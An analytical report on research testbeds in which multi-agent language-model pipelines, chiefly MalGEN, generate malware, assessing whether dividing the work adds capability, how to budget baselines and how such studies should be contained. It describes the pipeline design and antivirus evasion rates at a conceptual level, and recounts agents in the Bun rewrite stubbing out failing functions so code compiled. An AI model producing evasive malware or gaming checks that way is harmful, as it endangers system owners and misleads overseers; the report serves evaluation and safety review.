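# Multi-agent malware generation in research: judging what the division of labour adds and setting limits on the testbeds

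## What these testbeds are and what has to be judged

A multi-agent malware testbed is a research system in which several language-model components share the work of writing malicious software. One component breaks a stated aim into steps, others write and combine the code for those steps, and researchers examine the finished programs. Researchers who build these systems say that defenders need unfamiliar malware to test their products against, and that someone has to find out what AI models can do before attackers do.

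Few such systems exist. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a review of how researchers use language-model agents in security work, records no study of malware generation. MalGEN, the main example below, had been public for about a year by then, so the way the reviewers chose papers may partly explain the absence. Still, anyone judging a new study of this kind has little established work to compare it with.

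### The basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines malware as software intended to damage or disrupt a computer system, or to get into one without permission. Examples include viruses, spyware and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The individual operations inside such a program are mostly ordinary. A backup tool and a data thief's program both read a user's documents and copy them to a distant server; the difference is whether the user agreed. Security researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt said in NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware* that legitimate software would also do almost everything that malware does.

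That overlap is one source of dual use, where the same thing serves both protection and attack. Another is the skills involved. Bengio and colleagues give the example of finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker enter a system. Attackers and defenders both search for these flaws, and a defender who finds one first can repair it before an attacker exploits it. Bengio and colleagues warn policymakers that broad restrictions on such work can slow down defence as well.

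A language model is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including code. On its own, it gives an answer and stops. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions and tools, so that it can act, see what happened and act again. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it a role, tools, memory and further attempts. In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents with separate roles work towards one product, each passing its work to the next. All the roles may run on the same underlying model, in which case the agents have different instructions but the same learned knowledge.

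"Sandbox" has two meanings in this field, and a study may need both kinds. Malware analysts use the word for an isolated computer, usually a simulated one, where they run a suspicious program and record what it does. Bengio and colleagues use "sandboxing" for limits on the AI system itself, such as cutting off its internet access or restricting the files it can change. A research team can isolate the finished programs and still leave the agents that wrote them connected to the internet, so when a paper describes its experiments as sandboxed, readers should check which meaning applies.

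An antivirus engine is a program that checks whether a file appears malicious. Much of its work is comparing the file with signatures, which are patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware. Many engines also apply rules of thumb about what looks suspicious. A file that matches nothing is reported as clean, whether it is a new and dangerous program, a broken program that does nothing, or a harmless program such as a calculator.

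Researchers often describe what a program does using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims, and techniques, which are the means of achieving them. For example, "discovery" is the tactic of learning about a system one has entered, and reading the operating system's details is one technique for doing so. Office inventory software also reads these details, so an ATT&CK label records that a behaviour occurred but not its purpose.

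A cyber capability evaluation gives a model or an agent a set of security tasks and scores the results, ideally before the developer releases the model. Bengio and colleagues value these tests as early warning, but explain that a score comes out too high if the test material was in the model's training data and too low if the testers fail at elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. Outside groups, for example, have reportedly used scaffolds to get more cyber capability from some models than pre-release tests had found. An uplift study instead measures what an AI system adds for its user, by comparing how people perform with and without it.

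### From one chatbot to a division of labour

Early studies tested whether a chatbot could write malware at all. In *An Attacker's Dream?* (2023), Pa Pa, Tanizaki and colleagues used the language models then available to produce seven malware programs and two attack tools. The largest was about 400 lines long, and each took at most 90 minutes, including debugging. They also tried Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent that writes its own instructions for each step towards a goal. It produced code for all nine programs when the researchers described the goals in enough detail, but they still had to work out the right descriptions. Its success therefore reflects some mixture of the agent's ability and the researchers' knowledge, which the study was not designed to separate.

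Marcus Botacin, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, described a related result in a March 2024 talk. GPT-3, already an old model by then, had trouble producing complete malware from a complete description but did far better when the functions were described separately. A person had divided the task into those functions. This is limited evidence from one model, but it bears directly on the later pipelines, in which a model divides the task as well as writing the code.

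CETaS's *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), a briefing from the Alan Turing Institute for people who evaluate AI-written malicious code, found that some experts feared sophisticated new threats, while others saw models merely reassembling malicious code already on the internet. It also reported no noticeable rise in detections of novel malware since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. That was a fair observation in mid-2024, but detection counts leave out whatever the detectors missed, and it is seldom clear from a detected file who or what wrote it.

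The idea of separate roles came from ordinary software development. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) modelled a small software company with five roles: a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. Each role passes the next a document in a fixed format because, the researchers argued, information gets distorted when models converse freely. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes this arrangement as a fixed sequence that fixes how the task is divided before any code has run. Because the design is a general way of organising programming work and isn't specific to security, evidence about pipelines for harmless programs can help in judging pipelines for malicious ones.

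The malware studies of 2024 were small by comparison. Saha and Shukla (2025), in *MalGEN*, list a proof of concept by Adamec and Turčaník with four samples, made by prompting a model by hand, and a ransomware study by Yamin and colleagues with five. The ransomware study combined two models, but a person had to supervise them and check the output. Huang and colleagues generated 400 variants of malicious programs, of which 211 compiled into executables. Saha and Shukla describe their own work as the first structured coordination of agents for generating malware. The claim is plausible if the emphasis is on "structured", since they themselves report that Yamin and colleagues had already shown that two models could collaborate.

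### MalGEN

Bikash Saha (Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur) and Sandeep Kumar Shukla (International Institute of Information Technology, Hyderabad) argue that MalGEN is needed because the malware collections defenders use, though large, contain only what has already been caught. A detector trained on these collections will tend to recognise past malware, and testing it on them will overstate how well it detects new malware. Saha and Shukla therefore want a controlled supply of programs whose behaviour detectors have not met, and their ethics statement restricts its use to academic, defensive and educational research.

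Two versions of the paper are in circulation under the same name, and they differ so much in scale that a citation of "MalGEN" means little until one knows which of them it refers to. The first, of June 2025, reported ten samples, one for each of ten descriptions of malicious behaviour. The later version reports 977. Its design multiplies 120 descriptions by eight language models and two operating systems, Windows and Linux:

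120 × 8 × 2 = 1,920 settings

Each setting allowed one attempt, and about half of the attempts produced an executable program. In the first version, the researchers relied on VirusTotal, an online service that scans a file with many antivirus engines and collects the results. In the later version, they also ran the programs in an analysis sandbox and tried detectors that classify a program by its recorded behaviour.

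The pipeline has four components:

- The Task Planner turns a stated aim into an ordered list of sub-tasks and notes which of them depend on others.
- The Developer Agent writes a separate piece of code for each sub-task.
- The Code Integration Agent joins the pieces into one script.
- The Executable Builder packages the script as a program that runs on its own.

Suppose the aim were a harmless program that sorts holiday photographs into folders by month. A planner would break the task into finding the pictures, reading the date of each, creating a folder for every month and moving the files. A developer would write a short piece of code for each step. An integrator would make sure that the date read by one piece reaches the piece that moves the file, and a builder would package the result so that someone without programming tools could run it.

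MalGEN's components are agents only in a loose sense. Saha and Shukla describe one of them, the Executable Builder, as an application of standard packaging tools, a job that needs no language model. The others take in text and pass on text, and apart from basic checks, such as whether the joined script is syntactically valid, they do not see what their work does when it runs. If an agent must act and see the results, MalGEN is closer to a pipeline of model calls. This matters when someone cites the system as evidence of what autonomous agents can do, though it is not a criticism of the design.

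The paper is easiest to misread on evaluation. The architecture Saha and Shukla describe has no evaluating agent, even though their comparison with earlier work lists "planning, code generation, integration, and evaluation" as sub-tasks that autonomous agents carry out. The researchers test the finished program with outside tools and report the results in the paper's tables. No results go back to the planner or the developer, which the first version of the paper includes among its limitations.

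The later version reports that 45.71% of the samples went undetected. No component had adjusted these programs in response to the detectors' verdicts. A system that used those verdicts during generation would differ from this one and carry a different risk, even if it kept the same name and diagram, so an ethics board's approval of the first system would not cover it.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) repeats MalGEN's stated aim of stress-testing defenders but places it under "exploit generation", among tools that attack specific flaws in software. The heading fits poorly, since Saha and Shukla say they kept instructions for particular exploits out of their behaviour descriptions. Still, the survey shows that stating a defensive purpose does little to determine how others will understand or use the work.

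### Testing detectors and measuring models

A testbed of this kind can supply samples for testing detectors, or it can measure what a model can do, alone or in a pipeline. MalGEN does some of both. It runs its samples past antivirus engines and also compares eight models by how often they produce a working file. The two purposes need different evidence, so a study can be adequate for one and nearly worthless for the other.

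MalGEN produced 977 executables and failed to produce one in another 943 settings. Somebody testing an antivirus engine can ignore the failures and check whether the 977 files are really malicious, varied, and similar to what an attacker might use. If the aim is to measure capability, however, the failures are half of the finding, and leaving them out would make a middling result look impressive.

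The choice of models also matters differently depending on whether the aim is to produce test files or to measure what models can do. Saha and Shukla used small models that they could run on their own machines, with between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training). Small models are adequate for producing test files, because the size of the model that wrote a file makes no difference to an antivirus engine. If the aim is measurement, the conclusion applies only to small models under one particular scaffold. The figures don't show the upper limit for larger models, so they aren't grounds for reassurance or alarm about them.

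A detector test needs a benign control, a set of harmless programs made and packaged in the same way as the malware. Without it, an engine that reacts to the packaging would appear to have recognised malicious code. A measurement of the pipeline needs a single-agent baseline, in which one agent attempts the same task.

The files left after an experiment also have to be judged. Testing detectors requires actual malicious files, which somebody must store and which other researchers will ask for if they want to repeat the test. A team that only measures capability can record a score and delete the files. Sometimes it can avoid using malware at all. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers on biological risk often use harmless procedures that resemble the hazardous ones. Whether a harmless program can stand in for malware depends on the question, but a team that says it wants only to measure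 capability should be able to explain why it needs live malware. If the team also wants to test detectors, it has a better reason to keep samples, but also more responsibility for them.

### The questions for a judge

An evaluator, reviewer or ethics board has to make several separate decisions about such a study, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

A multi-agent pipeline may succeed because it divides the task, or because it gives the model more attempts and more computation than the baseline. If a single agent with the same budget does as well, the result tells us something about the model but is little evidence that the division of labour helps.

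A generated file can start without doing what its makers asked for, and neither an antivirus verdict nor a list of ATT&CK techniques establishes that it works as intended.

Whether attackers gain from the system depends on what they can already do without it and on which parts of an attack take them time or skill. Writing the malware may not be one of those parts.

Researchers need to be able to justify the work, contain it and publish it safely. A sound experiment can still produce too little knowledge to justify its risk. Malware can leak from a justified experiment, and even if none does, the files and instructions released with the paper can cause harm.

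## How dividing a programming task changes the result

Decomposition means splitting a goal into smaller tasks that agents can do separately and then combine. Most of the careful evidence about it comes from harmless work. Suppose a chain of shops keeps its sales in one file per month and wants a program that reads the files, computes the total for each branch and writes a short report. A single agent could write the whole program while seeing every part of it. A multi-agent pipeline would divide the work into planning, coding, integration and evaluation.

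### One program in four stages

The planner starts with the request, and perhaps a few sample files, and lists the program's parts, describing what each one receives and passes on. The sales program might have five: find the files, read them, tidy the entries, add up the totals and write the report. This makes a long task manageable because no later agent has to deal with all of it at once. But a mistake in the plan reaches every later part. If the shops record refunds as positive amounts in a separate column, and the plan is only to add up all the amounts, the coders can follow it perfectly and the totals will still be too high. A single agent could also overlook the refunds, but it would still have the sample files in view when writing the addition code.

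In the coding stage, an agent gets the description of one part and returns a short piece of code. Short pieces are easier to write than long programs, and several agents can work at the same time. Each piece can also be tested alone, for instance by feeding three invented sales to the part that adds them up. The typical new error is a mismatch between two pieces that are each correct on their own. For example, one may read 03/04 as 3 April and the other as 4 March when neither coder has seen the other's work.

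The integrator follows the plan to combine the finished pieces into one program. It can leave the inside of each piece alone and concentrate on the connections. Some bad connections are easy to find because they stop the program, as when the adding part receives text instead of numbers. Bad connections that let the program run but produce wrong results are worse. For example, if the reading part passes on amounts in pence and the report prints them as pounds, every branch appears to have sold a hundred times as much as it did. An agent that had written both parts would be less likely to mix up the units.

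The evaluator receives the finished program, the original request and, ideally, some sales files with known correct totals. It returns a verdict and perhaps a description of what went wrong. An evaluator that did not write the code can start from the request instead of the reasoning behind the code. Its typical error is to check the wrong thing. For example, it may pass a program because the report has a line for every branch, even though the totals are wrong. Expected totals don't help if they come from an agent that worked from the same faulty plan.

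Even with a complete log, it can be hard to tell which stage caused a failure. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software experience marked the point of failure in logs of multi-agent runs. All three picked the same step in only 73.88% of cases, though at least two agreed in 95.90%. A study that attributes its failures to the planner or the integrator should therefore explain who made that judgement and how.

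### A simple model of the chances

Let q be the chance that a part is right, n the number of parts, and r the chance that correct parts fit together. The chance that the whole program works is then

P = r × q^n

With five parts that are each right 95% of the time, and an 80% chance that they fit,

P = 0.8 × 0.95^5 ≈ 0.62

So parts that look nearly certain one by one can still give a program that fails almost four times in ten. Now let the pipeline check every part and rewrite it once if the check finds a fault. A part is then wrong only if both attempts fail, so its chance of being right rises to 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and

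P = 0.8 × 0.9975^5 ≈ 0.79

At this point integration is the limit. Even perfect parts would only bring P to 0.8.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when all the roles run on the same model. If the second attempt repeats the misreading that spoiled the first, the retry gains nothing and P stays at 0.62. But if a single misunderstanding spoils either all five parts or none of them, the chance that all five are right rises from 0.77 to 0.95, and P is 0.76 without any retry. Shared errors can therefore do less damage to a single run than independent ones, though retrying is much less likely to remove them.

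The calculation also assumes a reliable check. If the check misses half of the faulty parts, the retry brings P only to about 0.70. A check that compares each part with the plan cannot find a mistake in the plan, such as the missing refunds.

The value of r also changes with n. Five parts in a row have four joins. If the joins are equally risky and r is 0.8, each holds about 94.6% of the time. Ten parts have nine joins, so r drops to about 0.61. Finer division makes each part easier, which raises q, but it also adds joins that can fail.

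Whether to divide the task depends on a single agent's chance of completing it, which the formula leaves out. Suppose one agent also succeeds 62% of the time, and a reliable test of the finished program allows it a second try. Its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.38² ≈ 0.86, which beats the pipeline's 0.79, because a fresh attempt redoes the joins as well as the parts. The second try also takes more computation, since the agent rewrites the whole program where the pipeline would have rewritten one faulty part. Which arrangement looks better can therefore depend on how many attempts each gets and how the researchers measure the computation used, so they need an equal-budget comparison, in which both get the same number of attempts or the same computation.

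### What controlled comparisons have found

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and four kinds of team. The agents in an independent team work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent directs the others and checks their work. The members of a decentralised team discuss the task among themselves. A hybrid team has a director and some discussion. Instructions and tools were the same throughout, and the single agent got extra rounds of work to make up for the team's parallel members.

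The table gives the single agent's average success rate, and the relative change with the best and the worst kind of team.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
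| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%), but they did much better than a single agent on the financial tasks and much worse in the Minecraft game. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and a director then combined the findings. The game requires a player to craft objects in steps that depend on one another. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary. The sales program has both independent and dependent steps. Twelve agents can each take one monthly file, but none can check the report's totals until the entries are tidy.

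The software repairs, which are real faults from open-source projects collected in SWE-bench Verified, are the closest of these tasks to writing a program. All four kinds of team did slightly worse than the single agent, with success rates between 44.4% and 51.1%. But Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks for each combination of model and arrangement, so the uncertainty on each result is typically about 20 percentage points either way, and a difference of one or two points is meaningless. The results still make a large gain from teamwork on these tasks look unlikely, at least with those models.

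It is not entirely clear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues describe them as matched in the maximum number of rounds and in total reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Yet in their figures, single agents achieve about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralised teams, with nearly the same success rate (46.6% and 46.3%). If both had used the same number of tokens, their successes per thousand tokens should have been close. The 285% overhead that the researchers report for centralised teams is an increase in turns, from 7.2 to 27.7, rather than a measured increase in computation.

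Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set a tighter limit by fixing the number of "thinking tokens", the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning. They compared a single agent with five team designs. The main design, which resembles MalGEN, had a planner, a series of workers that each passed on their results, and a final step that combined them. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 37.6% for this pipeline and 38.0% for a pair of debating agents. With 100 tokens, the pipeline led by 36.4% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela consider that budget too small for useful reasoning by either.

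The result did not hold in every test. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 500 tokens, the pipeline scored 66.0% on one set of questions and the single agent scored 60.0%. Tran and Kiela found that the budget they requested from Gemini did not reliably control how much reasoning it did, and that a team's repeated calls produced more reasoning, so the pipeline may have scored higher partly for that reason. The questions required the models to chain several facts together and none involved writing code, so applying the finding to programming is an inference.

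Their explanation for the single agent's advantage applies more widely. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent has in view, and M the messages that pass between the members of a team. Since the agents write M from C, M cannot contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Information theorists call the formula the data processing inequality. In the sales example, a summary of the files can leave out the refund column, but it can't supply the data from a column the files never had.

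The inequality favours a single agent that makes perfect use of its context. Real models lose track of details in long or cluttered material, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to match a single agent there and sometimes beat it, because a well-chosen division can filter out what each part of the task doesn't need. The inequality also doesn't cover information from outside. An agent that runs the sales program on test files learns something that was in no agent's context before, so the inequality can't be used to determine whether a pipeline with real tests beats a single agent without them.

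Coordination overhead grows with the size of the team. On application-development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose again, while total tokens kept rising. A study that reports only tokens per agent can therefore make a team look more efficient than it is.

### How teams of agents fail

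*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a classification of failures that several later studies use. It derives 14 kinds of failure from a close reading of 150 logs and applies them to more than 1,600 logs from seven multi-agent systems. The failures fall into three groups, which the sales program can illustrate. The first is faulty system design, which might leave it unclear which agent should tidy the dates. The second is misalignment between agents, as when one states the date format and another ignores the message. The third is failed verification, as when the evaluator accepts a report because the file exists.

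The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) repeats a breakdown that attributes about 42% of failures to design, 37% to misalignment between agents, and the remaining fifth or so to verification. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, gives overall failure rates of 41% to 87% for the systems in the study. Neither set of figures is a forecast for current systems, because Cemri and colleagues used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which developers have since replaced, and because failure rates depend on how hard the chosen tasks are.

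Later work supports parts of this picture and adds to it. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) tested agents that can consult a stronger model and found that verification failures remained common in software repair tasks. When the agents did not control when they consulted the model, they often ignored its advice, a failure that cannot occur without a second agent. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected problems that developers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 63% of them were of types absent from the earlier classification's 14. The older classification is still more detailed on coordination between agents, so the newer one supplements it.

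The mix of failures also varies from system to system. In *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026), researchers sorted the failures of a team of coding agents by hand and attributed 48.28% to incorrect code, 34.48% to bad decomposition and 17.24% to running out of rounds. Those percentages would fit a sample of only 29 failures, so they are better as an illustration than as an estimate. Still, the way that team divided the work was a major source of its failures. A separate system for repairing software had no decomposition failures.

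Many such cases result from lost context. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that each agent sees only part of the context, so a system can fail in ways that none of its agents would fail alone. Testing the reader, the adder and the report writer separately would not reveal the confusion between pence and pounds.

Agents also copy one another's errors. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs from several fields, including coding. Mistakes in the first round accounted for fewer failures than later problems, such as agents failing to correct an error or agreeing on a wrong answer. Many of these later problems first appeared after the agents had seen one another's answers. Because the study covers only failed runs, it does not measure how often sharing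 answers prevented a failure.

In a pipeline, copying goes only from earlier stages to later ones. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which the later stages did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the pipeline produced a confident probability. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to count each stage as an independent check.

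Kim and colleagues report that errors were amplified 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the logs, and are not failure rates. When the researchers compared how often teams and single agents failed at the task, the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

### A large project: the translation of Bun

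Bun is a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, and most of its own code used to be in a programming language called Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how he translated 535,496 lines of that code into Rust in 11 days, with about 64 agents working at once at the peak. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so this is an insider's account of his employer's product.

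He spent about three hours with the model working out how to translate typical patterns, which produced a written guide. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it and one applied the corrections. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the writing at about two days. None of the code worked at that stage, and compiling it (turning it into a form a computer can run) later revealed about 16,000 errors. Most of the 11 days went on getting the pieces to compile, fit together and pass tests, which is r in the formula.

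Dividing the work also introduced errors. About two minutes into the full run, agents were interfering with one another's unsaved work because they shared a copy of the code. Later, when they had to get everything to compile, some agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. The code compiled more often but was no closer to working. In both cases a person noticed the problem and changed the process.

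Sumner's part was considerable. He decided to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, read the agents' output for most of the 11 days, compared old and new code side by side, and made the final decision to adopt the result. The old program also served as an exact specification, because an agent unsure what a file should do could check the original. Bun already had a test suite that did not depend on the language of its code. Sumner reports that on one Linux system all 60,624 tests, containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks, passed, and that no one had skipped or deleted any. A project that starts from a short description has no comparable specification or test suite.

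Even this suite missed some faults, and Sumner lists 19 regressions, or features that stopped working. One occurred because an instruction had ended up inside a debugging check. Test versions of the program ran the check, but the versions for ordinary users left it out, along with the instruction. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the new version number in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This supports Sumner's claim that the translation is in everyday use, but it isn't evidence about the code's quality.

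At list prices the work cost about $165,000, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He didn't give the same task to a single agent, so the project doesn't show how much of the success came from dividing it. Dividing the task did save time, since 64 agents working for 11 days did at most about 700 agent-days of work, which would take one agent nearly two years at the same pace. A pipeline can be worth using for its speed even if it doesn't make a correct result more likely, so a capability study should assess speed and correctness separately.

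### Do stronger models need the division less?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. If so, the set of tasks on which a team helps should steadily shrink as models improve. The idea is plausible, because an agent that can keep track of the whole sales program gains little from having it split into five parts, and it still has to do the extra work of fitting the parts together.

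The conclusion is stronger than the statistics justify. It depends on an interaction, in which the benefit of more agents falls as the single agent's score rises. This interaction was significant at first (p = 0.004), but only suggestive once the researchers corrected for the number of effects they had tested. It also did not hold in an analysis that allowed for the results coming from only six sets of tasks. The effect that held in both cases was a different one, that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better, which is unsurprising. The 45% rule did fit about 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in the software repair and command-line tasks, although each combination was tested on 20 tasks per arrangement.

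Other results also suggest that teams help weaker models more. On the financial tasks, centralised teams raised the success of Google's models from 28.0% to 74.0%, while OpenAI's models started higher and gained less, rising from 46.5% to 79.0%. Both Kim and colleagues and Tran and Kiela cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues in which the advantage of teams shrank as the models improved. Botacin's finding that the ageing GPT-3 did better with separate functions is consistent with this pattern.

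All of this concerns a fixed task, but people also give stronger models larger tasks. In the Bun example, a very capable model still worked in dozens of copies, with a guide to keep them consistent. As models get stronger, dividing the work may therefore stop helping with the sales program but still help with a program a thousand times as long. The malware pipeline MalGEN uses small, relatively weak models, which division probably helps most, so any gain measured there may not carry over to a stronger model on the same task.

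## Testing whether the division of labour adds capability

Saha and Shukla compared MalGEN's pipeline with a single agent. The executable rate, the share of attempts that produced a runnable program, was 30.31% with the single agent and 50.89% with the pipeline. They conclude that dividing the work makes generation substantially more reliable. The increase is real, but the pipeline also differed from the single agent in other ways, so it is less certain that dividing the work caused it.

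### MalGEN's comparison

MalGEN has 1,920 settings, one for each combination of 120 objectives, eight small open models and two operating systems. In the single-agent baseline, each model received a plain-language description of the objective and wrote the whole program directly.

Every model did better in the pipeline than alone, by about 15 to 29 percentage points. CodeLlama-7B had the lowest rates, 20.83% alone and 35.42% in the pipeline, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest, 52.50% and 81.25%.

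Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two averages, which would be a little over three standard errors even if only the 120 objectives counted as independent observations. The 1,920 settings are not independent trials, because each objective is repeated for every model and operating system.

The size of the baseline is less clear. All eight single-agent percentages correspond to a whole number of successes out of 120, while five of the eight pipeline percentages fit a total of 240 but not 120. If the baseline also had 240 runs per model, the chance that all eight success counts would be even is about 1 in 256. Saha and Shukla may have run the baseline only once per objective, perhaps on one operating system. The pipeline's successes were split about evenly between Linux and Windows, so using one system would probably change the results little, but a reviewer should ask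 how many baseline runs there were and on which systems.

Saha and Shukla sorted the pipeline's 943 failures into five categories, which the sales program from the previous section can illustrate.

| Category | Failures | Share | What it would look like in the sales program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax or build failure | 248 | 26.30% | A line of code breaks off halfway |
| Dependency or import failure | 196 | 20.79% | The code relies on a spreadsheet library that is missing |
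| Integration conflict | 171 | 18.13% | The adding part expects numbers and receives text |
| Packaging failure | 142 | 15.06% | The script exists, but the builder cannot turn it into a stand-alone program |
| Several overlapping causes | 186 | 19.72% | The logs show more than one of these problems |

The 171 integration conflicts result from dividing the work, since a single agent has no separately written pieces to join. They occurred in 8.9% of the 1,920 settings, and some of the failures with overlapping causes may also belong in this category. The pipeline still outperformed the single agent, so it must have avoided many failures of other kinds, though which kinds is unknown. Saha and Shukla mention incomplete logic, missing imports, unresolved dependencies and inconsistent structure as problems of the single agent, but they give no single-agent counts to compare with the table.

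All the rates in this comparison concern whether a file came out at the end, and not whether it does what its description asks.

### More attempts

The single agent generated its program in one call. The pipeline called the model once to plan, once for each sub-task and once to integrate the results, so a plan with five sub-tasks took seven calls. Saha and Shukla do not report how many tokens each arrangement used. The pipeline's calls were probably shorter, but it almost certainly used more computation in total, and a single agent might also have done better with that much computation.

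A rough calculation shows how little extra help would be enough. Let f be the share of settings in which a model fails alone. As in the earlier example of a second try, its chance of success with two independent tries would be

P = 1 − f²

For CodeGemma-7B, f is 0.7167 and P is 48.6%. The table applies the formula to all eight models. Its last column is calculated from the single-agent rates Saha and Shukla published and is not a result they reported.

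| Model | Alone | Pipeline | Two independent tries alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-7B | 28.33% | 50.83% | 48.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.83% | 35.42% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 31.67% | 52.08% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 33.33% | 52.92% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-v1.5 | 27.50% | 45.83% | 47.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 25.00% | 49.17% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 23.33% | 39.58% | 41.2% |
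| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.50% | 81.25% | 77.4% |
| Average | 30.31% | 50.89% | 50.6% |

The averages are almost identical, and for five of the eight models the calculated figure is higher than the pipeline's. The calculation also matches the pipeline on which model gains the most. A second independent try adds f(1 − f), which is largest when a model fails about half the time. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was the only model near that point, and it gained the most points from the pipeline. Its large gain is therefore weaker evidence that teamwork especially benefits the best model.

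This does not prove that two tries would have done as well. The formula assumes that tries are independent, which is doubtful because a model may repeat its own misreading. It also gives an implausible average of about 90% for seven tries. In MalGEN's own set-up, a second try would have added nothing, because Saha and Shukla set the models to choose the most probable next token, so the same input always gives the same output. A fair test of repeated attempts would have to let the attempts differ.

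To match the pipeline, a second try would have to turn about 30% of the single agent's failed runs into successes. If it rescued only 10%, the single agent's success rate would reach about 37%, and two-thirds of the pipeline's advantage would remain. Nobody has measured what share a second try rescues for MalGEN, but an equal-budget comparison would measure it.

Results on other tasks suggest that the omission matters. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined the baselines in nine published comparisons of teams and single agents. The weakest type is a "greedy" single pass, in which the model gives one answer and always takes the most probable next token. MalGEN uses this type of baseline. In 123 cases, a team beat a greedy pass and the study also included a stronger baseline that combined several separate answers from one agent. In 53 of those cases, the team had no advantage over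 the stronger baseline.

Only 15 of the 53 lost advantages had been clearly larger than chance, so the stronger baseline often removed an advantage that was already uncertain. The nine studies are also not a random sample. Six were sceptical audits, and two were the comparisons by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela from the previous section, so the audit partly re-examines the same evidence.

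One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, shows most clearly how the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated reached 71.5%. A majority vote over the answers those agents gave before debating reached 74.7% and took less computation. A study with only the single answer as its baseline would have reported a gain of 4.5 points from debating.

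Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses cases like this to derive a rule that a reviewer can apply without statistics. A reviewer can conclude that a team gains something over a particular baseline only if the baseline had at least as much of the relevant resource as the team. If a baseline with no more of the resource did equally well, that is enough to show that the team has no advantage over the best a single agent could do. MalGEN's pipeline beat a baseline that probably had much less computation, so under this rule its result neither establishes a gain from coordination nor rules one out.

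Counting agents is a poor way to equalise the budgets. For a debate among K agents over T rounds, in which each agent reads the others' latest messages, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the number of single answers that use the same number of tokens:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)a

Here *a* is the share of a single call's tokens that make up the answer rather than the instructions. With five agents, three rounds and *a* = 0.5, k is 15 + 2 × 20 × 0.5 = 35. A baseline of five answers would match the number of agents but use only a seventh of the tokens. The formula doesn't fit a pipeline like MalGEN, where agents pass on plans and code instead of debating, but tokens can be counted the same way. The integrator has to read all the code the developer wrote, so that code counts once as output and again as input.

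### Two tests on harmless programs

Most of the comparisons in *PACE* use questions with short answers. Writing a long program is different because a weak model may manage a short piece but lose track of the whole, and repeated attempts at the whole would not fix that. This is the best argument for taking MalGEN's explanation seriously. Harmless programming tasks offer a closer test of it than short-answer questions do.

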